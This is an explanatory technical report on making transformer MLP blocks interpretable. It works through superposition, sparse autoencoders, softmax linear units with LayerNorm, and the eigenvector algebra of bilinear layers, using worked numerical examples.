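# Redesigning transformer MLP blocks to be readable: softmax linear units, bilinear layers and sparse experts

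## The MLP block and why its neurons are hard to read

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention step, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one word at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer trained networks, made early progress with attention but much less with MLP blocks. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called this failure "a major blocker to further progress". Softmax linear units, bilinear layers and layers of sparsely used experts are three alternative designs for the block. Each changes the block's arithmetic, and there is reason to think each would let people understand more of what the block computes.

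### What the block computes

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of d numbers. A layer never replaces that vector. It adds to it, twice:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. (The two lines leave out normalisation steps, which for any single input come close to a mere rescaling.) The MLP block applies the same function to each token's vector separately:

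MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁, with m rows and d columns, expands the vector to m numbers, and b₁ is a constant offset. The function σ then acts on each of the m numbers separately. ReLU, the simplest choice, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GeLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, close to u · sigmoid(1.7u), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. W₂, with d rows and m columns, projects the result back down to the width of the stream. The original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) had d = 512 and m = 2,048, and a hidden layer four times as wide as the stream remained typical for blocks of this form. At that ratio, the MLP block holds about two thirds of a layer's weights.

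Many released models now use variants of the plain MLP block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, name two: Llama 3 has a gated block, which multiplies two projections of the input together, and DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts. This section still starts with the plain block, because the redesigns in this report are responses to how hard it is to read.

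Let h = σ(W₁x + b₁) be the hidden activations. Apart from the constant b₂, the block's output is h₁ times the first column of W₂, plus h₂ times the second column, and so on up to m. If each hᵢ stood for one recognisable property of the text, the block would be a list of m rules of the form "to the extent that property i is present, add vector i to the stream", and reading the network would mostly mean going through such rules one by one.

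### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron here is one of the m hidden coordinates hᵢ. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, so that the length of an activation vector along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues add the causal requirement that pushing the activations along the direction should change the model's behaviour to match. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

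The best-known polysemantic neuron is in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs and paws. Images generated to excite the neuron contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Language models have neurons like this too, and apparently more of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues had earlier found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small language model, according to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

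Some of these neurons may track a single real property for which people have no word. Elhage and colleagues could not rule that out, but thought it simpler to suppose that the network had combined unrelated features in one neuron. Either way, a list of rules explains very little when its entries read "To the extent that the text is Korean, or a citation, or an HTTP request, add vector i." The ambiguity also multiplies from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues pointed out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

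### Why anyone looks at single neurons

We have a reason to expect the hidden coordinates of an MLP block to carry meaning, but that reason does not apply to the residual stream. Components connect to the stream through matrix multiplications and additions. If we multiply everything that enters the stream by any invertible d × d matrix M, and build M⁻¹ into every matrix that takes input from it, the stream's coordinates change but the model's output stays the same (leaving normalisation aside). Any one coordinate is therefore no more likely to carry meaning than any other direction. Researchers say that such a space has no privileged basis.

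This trick fails in the hidden layer because the function σ acts along particular axes, so the rotation no longer cancels. For example, if two hidden units have values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, the values become (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The axes along which σ acts are the neurons, and they form a privileged basis. It therefore makes sense to ask what a neuron means, and it is plausible, though not guaranteed, that features line up with neurons.

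### Superposition

The leading explanation for why neurons are often hard to read is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, a layer with two dimensions might have three features to represent: the text is in Korean, the text is about chess, and the text is a recipe. Only two directions can be perpendicular in two dimensions, but three fit if they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives these corners the coordinates (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). We can read the features back by measuring the activation vector along each direction and applying ReLU.

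| Features present | Measured along Korean, chess, recipe | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Korean and chess | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the overlap produces only negative errors, and ReLU removes them. With two present, each is recovered at half strength, and with three, all of them cancel out. The error rate depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, the scheme fails on only about one in a hundred of the texts that contain any of them. If each is present half the time, it fails on more than half of those texts. For rare features, the triangle is therefore better than giving Korean and chess a dimension each and losing recipes entirely. But the coordinates are harder to read, because the first is 1 for Korean and −½ for both chess and recipes,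 and the second is positive for chess and negative for recipes.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks on synthetic data with known features and found that the networks packed in more features as the features became rarer. The simplest networks applied ReLU only at the output, as in the triangle. Others applied it in the hidden layer, which is closer to a real MLP block. One of these had 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron represented one feature when features were common, but neurons became polysemantic when features were rare enough. At intermediate rarity, the same model contained both kinds. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron appears to represent only one feature if a person inspects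 just the examples that activate it most, so a person's label for a neuron also needs checking against weaker activations.

Language has many rare features. For example, a language model can learn something about many people who are each presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. If superposition lets a network represent such features with little added error, then the network can represent as many features as a much larger one without superposition. Removing superposition would then effectively shrink the network. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues removed superposition by penalising hidden activations, but this increased the loss (the prediction error that training minimises).

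Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and neurons can be polysemantic without it. Features may have directions that are perpendicular to one another but lie at an angle to the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes this case from superposition.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, which is harder to fix by design. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one hidden unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still weren't cleanly monosemantic. They explained the result with a model of a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Four features A, B, C and D occur equally often, one at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and must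 guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. They concluded that no architecture would yield fully monosemantic language models, since language models train on cross-entropy loss. Their argument doesn't rule out designs that make some neurons clearer, and it doesn't apply to designs that don't depend on clear neurons.

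### Reading afterwards or building differently

The more common response leaves the model as it is and trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on its activations. The SAE computes a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), and uses them to reconstruct the activations as ĥ = W_d f + b_d. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|, where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Each column of W_d is then a candidate feature direction, and there can be far more columns than neurons. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, using 8 billion activation vectors. The model performs as before, but the SAE describes its activations only approximately, and its failures can be hard to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports mixed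 success on MLP layers, where many features were clearer than the neurons but many others never became active. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Plain neurons may also be more useful than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, and that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features. An SAE or a redesigned block therefore has to improve on an ordinary block that is already partly readable. This is a lower standard than it may seem, though, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement can do something quite different on other text.

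The other response is to change the block before training. Softmax linear units (SoLU) replace GeLU with a function that makes large hidden values suppress small ones, which favours features that have their own neuron. Bilinear layers drop the elementwise nonlinearity and multiply two linear projections of the input, so every output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Expert layers divide the block into many small MLPs, called experts, and a trained router picks the few that process each token.

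SoLU and expert layers are meant to have meaningful units, so that a person can look at a neuron or an expert and say what it is for. Bilinear layers are meant to make the weights understandable without interpreting the hidden units. Elhage and colleagues compare a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables; a line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for. Researchers could avoid this problem in small transformers without MLP blocks by rewriting them in a form that skipped the intermediate activations, but the nonlinearity in an MLP block prevents that. A bilinear layer allows it again, at least within the layer. Its hidden units may be just as mixed, but its weights describe exactly how inputs combine into outputs without reference to those units. The inputs and outputs must still be interpreted some other way,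 because the residual stream has no privileged basis to give them meaning.

Because the three designs have such different aims, "more interpretable" has no single meaning across them. For each design, we first need to establish what became readable and by which measure, since a quick label from a human rater is weaker evidence than an intervention that changes the model's output as the label predicts. We also need to establish how much the design worsens loss or speed, or adds parameters or compute. An expert layer can hold many times the parameters of an ordinary block while doing the same amount of computation per token, so it may look efficient or wasteful depending on which of the two a comparison holds fixed.

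## The algebra of softmax linear units: what the softmax suppresses and LayerNorm restores

Softmax linear units (SoLU) keep the MLP block's matrices W₁ and W₂ and mainly change the activation function between them. Let u = W₁x + b₁ be the m numbers that enter this function, one for each neuron.

### From GeLU to SoLU

GeLU multiplies each uᵢ by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below uᵢ, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) approximates by sigmoid(1.702uᵢ). Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

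softmax(u)ᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(u_m))

The sigmoid is a softmax over just two numbers, one of which is always zero, because sigmoid(u) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(0)). Under GeLU, the fraction that a neuron keeps depends on how its value compares with a constant. Under SoLU, it depends on how the value compares with those of all the other neurons on the same token:

SoLU(u) = u ⊙ softmax(u)

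The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

### What the softmax suppresses

Elhage and colleagues wanted lateral inhibition, approximate sparsity and superlinearity, which they thought might discourage polysemantic neurons. Lateral inhibition is a neuroscience term for an active neuron damping its neighbours. If a layer has two neurons and both have the value 1, the softmax linear unit outputs 0.5 for each. If the second neuron's value rises to 4, the first neuron's output drops to 0.05, although its own input hasn't changed. GeLU would output 0.84 for the first neuron in both cases.

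One of the paper's examples has four neurons:

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

To two decimals, the result is (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). The ones shrink almost to zero, but each four also falls by about half because the other four is equally large. A neuron's output under SoLU thus depends on the other activations in the layer, even when the neuron is among the strongest.

The output is sparse because the fractions add up to 1, so at most one neuron can keep more than half of its value, and at most nine can keep more than a tenth. The sparsity is only approximate because SoLU makes values small, whereas ReLU sets negative values to exactly zero.

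Superlinearity means that doubling the input more than doubles the output. SoLU turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.48, 0, 0, 0), and (2, 0, 0, 0) into (1.42, 0, 0, 0). The effect fades once a neuron has nearly all the softmax weight, so raising its input from 4 to 8 only slightly more than doubles the output, from 3.79 to 7.99.

The softmax is hardest on features that run across several neurons, as they do in superposition. The paper contrasts two cases:

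SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first vector is twice as long as the second. But (2, 2, 2, 2) is a rotation of (4, 0, 0, 0), so those two have the same length. SoLU turns (2, 2, 2, 2) into (½, ½, ½, ½), a quarter of its original length, while (4, 0, 0, 0) keeps about 95% of its length. In general, a feature that activates k neurons equally keeps at most 1/k of its size, however strong it is, while a feature with its own neuron has no such limit.

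Examples with four neurons make it look too easy for a single neuron to keep its value, because every neuron at zero still adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. In a layer of 2,048 neurons with all the others at zero, a neuron at 4 keeps less than 3% of its value, and it would have to reach about 7.6 to keep half. If the others are at −4 instead, the neuron at 4 keeps 59%. A wide layer therefore has to learn either large positive values or strongly negative values for the other neurons to give a feature its own clearly visible neuron.

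The penalty applies when one feature is spread across many neurons, so it encourages features to line up with neurons, but it does not discourage several features from sharing one neuron. If Korean text and chess commentary both produce (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU preserves both activations, and the first neuron is polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models with only one active hidden unit at a time, which is the extreme case of the competition that SoLU sets up, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

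### The extra LayerNorm

SoLU on its own made the models perform considerably worse. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm between the activation function and W₂. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(v) = (v − mean(v)) / std(v)

LayerNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The examples below leave these out because they are the same for every token, so they can't restore information about a particular vector's scale.

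The first reason for adding LayerNorm was an intuition that it might fix problems with activation scale and make training easier. The intuition is reasonable because, by the arithmetic above, ten equally strong neurons each keep at most a tenth of their value, so the same feature would reach W₂ at very different strengths depending on how many others were present.

But LayerNorm does more than tidy up the scale. Multiplying every entry of v by a positive number α multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by α, and the α cancels:

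LN(αv) = (αv − α mean(v)) / (α std(v)) = LN(v)

The softmax denominator is exactly such a factor. Call it Z = exp(u₁) + … + exp(u_m). It has one value per token, which all the neurons share, so SoLU(u) = (1/Z) · u ⊙ exp(u), and therefore

LN(SoLU(u)) = LN(u ⊙ exp(u))

The denominator has no effect on the output of the LayerNorm, so a model with the plain activation u · exp(u), which treats each neuron separately, would compute the same thing. Elhage and colleagues point out that, ignoring differences in numerical precision, one could train this simpler model and switch to SoLU afterwards, adding the denominator only for people who inspect the neurons.

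*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) applies SoLU to image models and keeps the normalisation step, so the same cancellation occurs there.

Some competition between neurons survives LayerNorm, because the exponential exaggerates differences and LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation that is large whenever any neuron is large. Suppose one of four neurons has the value 1. If the other three are at zero, LayerNorm puts it 2.31 above them. If one of the others rises to 4, the gap between the first neuron and the two still at zero shrinks to 0.03, about 80 times less. With ReLU in place of SoLU and the same LayerNorm, the gap would shrink by a factor of about 4. The extra suppression comes from SoLU's factor exp(u), which LayerNorm does not remove.

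In the larger models, Elhage and colleagues split the hidden layer across several processors and applied the softmax and LayerNorm separately to each part. The denominator still cancels within each part, but neurons in different parts no longer suppress one another. With inputs (4, 0, 4, 0), the softmax linear unit reduces each 4 to 1.96 if all four neurons share a softmax, but only to 3.93 if they are split into (4, 0) and (4, 0). A feature could in principle avoid this suppression by using one neuron in each part. In informal checks, Elhage and colleagues saw no substantial effect of the split on performance or interpretability.

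### How a faint pattern regains its strength

What LayerNorm undoes is the suppression of a vector as a whole. Compare a faint pattern on two neurons with a strong one:

SoLU(1, 1, 0, 0) ≈ (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)

SoLU(4, 4, 0, 0) ≈ (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0)

Someone reading the neurons would find the first pattern about five times weaker than the second, but LayerNorm maps both to (1, 1, −1, −1). SoLU reduces (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) to about (0.03, 0.03, 0, 0), which LayerNorm also maps to (1, 1, −1, −1). Before the gains and offsets are applied, LayerNorm's output always has length √m unless all the entries are equal. W₂ therefore receives as long a vector for a token on which no neuron rises above 0.1 as for a token on which one neuron reaches 10.

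This matters because Elhage and colleagues read the activations before the LayerNorm. There is a good reason to do so: after the mean has gone, a neuron at zero no longer looks inactive, and in the examples just given the two silent neurons end up at −1. But the values before the LayerNorm can mislead in a specific way. Let hᵢ be the SoLU value of neuron i, wᵢ its column in W₂, and w̄ the average of the columns. Ignoring the gains and offsets again, the block's output is

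(1 / std(h)) · Σ hᵢ (wᵢ − w̄) + b₂

On any one token, the values hᵢ are a good guide to the neurons' relative influence, because LayerNorm divides them all by the same std(h). This divisor changes between tokens, so a neuron with an activation of 0.3 on one text can change the output more than the same neuron at 3 on another. Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by collecting the texts on which it is most active. This method compares activations between tokens without adjusting for std(h), so it misses texts on which the whole layer's activations are small.

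Elhage and colleagues came to believe that LayerNorm restored performance at least partly because it allowed superposition to be "smuggled through in smaller activations". Barez and colleagues still give this explanation in 2026, and describe LayerNorm as amplifying the secondary neurons that the softmax has suppressed. But LayerNorm divides all the neurons on a token by the same number, so it can't raise a weak neuron relative to a strong one, and patterns of small activations regain their strength only on tokens where no neuron dominates.

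### Two tiers of features

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from this that SoLU models learn something like two tiers of features. First-tier features line up with neurons, and when one is present it dominates the activations. Second-tier features are spread across many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is present, because LayerNorm scales them up only then.

A four-neuron example shows how this could work. Feature A adds (4, 0, 0, 0) to u, and feature B adds (1, 1, −1, −1).

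| Features present | u | After SoLU (what people read) | After LayerNorm (what W₂ receives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| A and B | (5, 1, −1, −1) | (4.89, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

When both features are present, W₂ receives almost exactly what it receives for A alone, and B is lost. When only B is present, W₂ receives a vector as long as the one for A, although the first neuron's activation is only 0.44, compared with 3.79 for A. Someone who looked only at this neuron's strongest activations would see A and miss B.

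Like superposition in general, this arrangement does little harm if second-tier features are seldom active at the same time as first-tier ones. It would explain how superposition can coexist with neurons that look more interpretable, since the exponential still favours representing some features with single neurons. First-tier features become easier to find, but second-tier features may be harder to find than in an ordinary model, where they would at least have shown up as visible clutter.

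Researchers can test the hypothesis on a single neuron whose strongest examples share a clear meaning. They collect texts from across the neuron's range of activation, once using the values before the LayerNorm and once using those after it. The strong examples should mostly fit the meaning in both collections. Among the weak examples, many more should fail to fit in the collection from after the LayerNorm, because the LayerNorm amplifies small activations on tokens where the whole layer's activations are small. Elhage and colleagues reported finding this difference, though their check was informal and unblinded.

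Even if unrelated texts clearly appeared at low activation, that wouldn't prove that the network uses these faint patterns, because LayerNorm scales up faint noise as readily as faint features. A more direct test would be to delete the patterns on tokens where all activations are low and measure how much the model's predictions get worse. If the loss barely changed, the original explanation, that LayerNorm helps mainly with scale and training, would be more plausible than a hidden second tier of features.

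## The algebra of bilinear layers: an MLP written as a table of pairwise interactions

Bilinear layers are meant to make a model's weights readable, whereas SoLU is meant to make its neurons readable. Versions of bilinear layers go back to 2007. Sharkey's *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) proposed using them to make transformers easier to analyse. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), which Sharkey co-authored, turned the proposal into a working method. An earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), credits Sharkey's note as its inspiration.

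### From a gated unit to a table of products

The starting point is the gated block from the first section, known as a gated linear unit (GLU):

GLU(x) = P [(Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)]

W and V each have m rows and d columns, and P projects the result back to the width of the residual stream, like W₂ in the plain block. In SwiGLU, the common version, σ(z) = z · sigmoid(βz), usually with β = 1. A bilinear layer leaves out σ:

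Bilinear(x) = P [(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

This is a smaller change than it may seem. Setting β to 0 in SwiGLU fixes the sigmoid at ½, which leaves a bilinear layer with its output halved.

Let w be a row of W and v the same row of V. The hidden unit that belongs to them computes

(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The matrix wvᵀ is a d × d table whose entry in row i and column j is the weight the unit puts on the product xᵢxⱼ. Pearce and colleagues call it an interaction matrix. SwiGLU has no such table because the sigmoid would multiply every entry by a number that depends on the whole input.

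The m tables, one for each hidden unit, form a block of numbers with three indices, or a third-order tensor. Multiplying by P turns it into d tables, one for each coordinate of the output. These tables make the computation explicit, but they contain many more numbers than the original matrices. With d = 512 and m = 2,048, W, V and P contain about 3 million numbers, and the d tables contain 134 million. To learn anything from them, people need a way to find the few entries or directions that matter.

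Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of entries (i, j) and (j, i) in each table affects the output, so we can replace both entries with their average. This keeps the symmetric part of the matrix, ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), and drops the antisymmetric part, ½(wvᵀ − vwᵀ), which contributes zero for every x. It also removes differences between layers that don't affect the output, such as swapping W and V. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) points out that two bilinear layers with different weights but the same symmetric tensor compute the same function. The converse also holds, so each function corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor.

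### The eigenvectors of one output

Suppose we care about one direction u in the output, such as the direction that makes the next token more likely to be "good". The layer's output along u is a weighted sum of hidden units, so it has a single interaction matrix Q:

u · Bilinear(x) = xᵀQx

An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. A symmetric d × d matrix always has d eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d that are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, with real eigenvalues. In terms of these,

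xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + … + λ_d(e_d·x)²

The sum has no cross terms between different eigenvectors, because the weight of such a term would be eᵢᵀQeⱼ = λⱼ(eᵢ·eⱼ), which is zero for perpendicular eigenvectors. This reduces the table of d² interactions to d separate contributions, which we can rank by the size of their eigenvalues. Keeping the k largest gives the best rank-k approximation to Q.

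An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, because replacing e by −e leaves (e·x)² the same. The eigenvalue alone determines whether the contribution is positive or negative. An eigenvector with positive and negative entries therefore responds strongly to an input that matches either its positive part or its negative part, but if the input matches both, their contributions to e·x cancel.

The simplest example is a unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which computes x₁x₂. Its table has a single 1 in the first row and second column, and the symmetric version has ½ in both off-diagonal places:

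Q = [0, ½; ½, 0]

Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½). The eigenvectors are therefore (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½:

x₁x₂ = ½ · (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − ½ · (x₁ − x₂)²/2

| Input x | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 25/4 | −1/4 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 9/4 | −9/4 | 0 |
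| (−2, −3) | 25/4 | −1/4 | 6 |

If x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two features, the unit works like a logical AND. One feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally and their contributions cancel, while both features together mostly activate the positive one. An AND-like product therefore appears as a pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs. Pearce and colleagues found such a pair, 0.62 and −0.66, in a small language model's circuit for negated sentiment.

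Every hidden unit has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|), which have opposite signs unless w and v are parallel. Someone who inspected only the positive eigenvector in the example would conclude that the unit detects x₁ + x₂ and wrongly expect it to respond to x₁ alone, so the eigenvectors of an output have to be interpreted together. The last row of the table shows that a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x.

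### What to compute depends on what is known

The most direct analysis is possible when we already have meaningful features for both the input and the output. Suppose x is a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a feature's direction and aᵢ is its strength. Then

xᵀQx = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (dᵢᵀQdⱼ)

The number dᵢᵀQdⱼ depends only on the weights and measures how much features i and j together contribute to the output. Sharkey called such layers "additively pairwise nonlinear" because we can study each pair separately and add up the results. This doesn't work for ordinary MLPs. For example, if three features each have strength 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2) is active only when all three are present, so the effect of any two depends on the third. However, no single bilinear layer can compute this three-way AND exactly, so a bilinear model needs two layers to do it.

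Sharkey hoped that this would help if networks represent an exponentially large number of features. People might then understand the features through the rules that construct them, much as they understand a program from its code without tracing every possible run. He marked this part of the note as speculative.

In practice, the features usually come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one trained on the layer's input and one on its output. Pearce and colleagues used SAEs that keep 30 features active per token. On any one token, an output feature then depends on at most 465 of the roughly 2 million pairs that a dictionary of 2,048 features allows, counting each feature's pair with itself. But the calculation is no longer exact, because the input SAE only approximates x.

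If we know only which outputs matter, we can compute Q for each of them and use its eigenvectors, as above. For the final layer, the obvious output directions are the ones in the residual stream that raise the probability of each possible next token. For earlier layers, Pearce and colleagues again took the directions from SAEs. We can then use the weights to explain how the model computes a feature, but finding the feature required data and a second network.

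Without known features, we can look for the layer's dominant outputs with a higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey suggested in his note. We flatten each of the d tables into a row of d² numbers, stack the rows into a matrix, and apply an ordinary singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. Each piece consists of one output direction and one interaction matrix, which has its own eigenvectors. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the largest piece separated digits with a strong vertical line from those with a horizontal one.

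Both decompositions rank directions by the size of the weights. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is unimportant if real inputs never vary along it, and one with a small eigenvalue may matter if inputs are large in that direction. The best approximation to Q therefore may not best approximate what the layer does on actual text.

### Biases add linear and constant terms

So far the layer can only weigh products. Adding a bias to each projection changes this:

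(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c

In an ordinary MLP, a bias only adds a constant before the activation function. In a bilinear layer, each bias also multiplies the other projection, which creates linear terms. For example, (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) equals x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1. The linear terms allow the layer to give different outputs for x and −x. With inputs of 0 and 1, the layer can also compute any two-input logic gate, such as OR, which is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).

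To include biases, we append a constant 1 to the input, giving x′ = (x, 1), and append the biases to W and V as an extra column. The rest of the algebra stays the same. Each table gains one row and one column, which contain the linear terms, except for the corner where they meet, which contains the constant.

Pearce and colleagues found that trained models often don't use this flexibility, and they left biases out of most of their models because omitting them did not harm performance. In a transformer, the residual stream already carries x past the layer unchanged, which may be one reason the layer doesn't need linear terms.

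### How far the equivalence goes

Pearce and colleagues describe the eigenvector decomposition as "fully equivalent to the layer's original computations". For a single layer and a chosen output, this is true by construction if we keep all d eigenvectors, but this doesn't mean that the eigenvectors are the right units for understanding the layer.

Features in superposition are not perpendicular, as eigenvectors must be. Suppose an output responds to two features with directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and computes (a·x)² + (b·x)². The eigenvectors of its interaction matrix are (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between a and b, and (0.45, −0.89), which is perpendicular to the first. Their eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The decomposition reproduces the output perfectly, but neither feature is one of its eigenvectors. For the triangle of Korean, chess and recipes from the first section, the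 same kind of sum gives 1.5(x₁² + x₂²). Every direction is then an eigenvector, and the function no longer contains the three features, so no analysis of this output alone could recover them.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees monosemantic eigenvectors, and they expect that requiring the eigenvectors to be perpendicular does the most harm when an output has many large eigenvalues. They suggest relaxing this requirement by applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor itself. A standard alternative is the canonical polyadic decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of terms that each combine one vector per index. These vectors need not be perpendicular. A bilinear layer already has this form, with one term for each hidden unit. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, review a condition under which such a decomposition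 is unique. For a tensor with d = 512, the condition can hold for at most 767 terms, far fewer than the layer's 2,048 hidden units. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the layer's decomposition might still be unique. Finding the smallest number of terms is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

The eigenvectors also depend on how we measure length and angle in the residual stream. As the first section explained, we can change the stream's coordinates without changing the model, leaving normalisation aside. For example, if we store 2x₁ in place of x₁ and halve the matching weight, a unit that computes x₁x₂ still does so, but its positive eigenvector now corresponds to 2x₁ + x₂ rather than x₁ + x₂. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that this freedom matters only when people analyse layers separately, because it cancels in the network as a whole.

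Normalisation removes most of this freedom but creates another problem. Transformers usually normalise x before it enters the MLP block. RMSNorm, a common method, divides x by the root of the mean of its squared entries. Writing r² for that mean, and absorbing any learned gains into W and V, we get

output = xᵀQx / r²

On a given token, every eigenvector's contribution is divided by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change. But the divisor depends on the whole input, including parts that Q ignores. If Q computes x₁x₂ and the input has a third coordinate, the output is 1.38 for (2, 3, 0) but 0.37 for (2, 3, 6). The layer is no longer purely pairwise, because any strong feature weakens all the others. LayerNorm made SoLU activations hard to compare between tokens in much the same way.

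Normalisation lets us bound the error from discarding eigenvectors. After RMSNorm, the squared length of the input is at most d, so if every discarded eigenvalue is smaller than ε in absolute value, the output changes by less than dε on any input. Ordinary MLPs have no guarantee this simple, although the bound is loose when d is large.

Researchers have also tried to stop normalisation from interfering with the algebra. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) divided by a single average instead of a separate number for each input, and absorbed that average into the weights after training. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models of about 500 million parameters and kept RMSNorm. He argued in the comments that RMSNorm also fits the algebra, but didn't give the derivation. He conceded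 that another normalisation in his models, inside attention, does not fit.

### Stacking layers

Depth is a harder problem than any of these. Each output of one bilinear layer is a sum of products of two inputs. A second layer multiplies pairs of those outputs, which gives products of four inputs, and L layers give products of 2^L inputs, or 4,096 for twelve layers. Biases or a residual stream add terms of all lower degrees. For three layers and 256 inputs, a table of interactions for the entire network would need 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, entries for each output.

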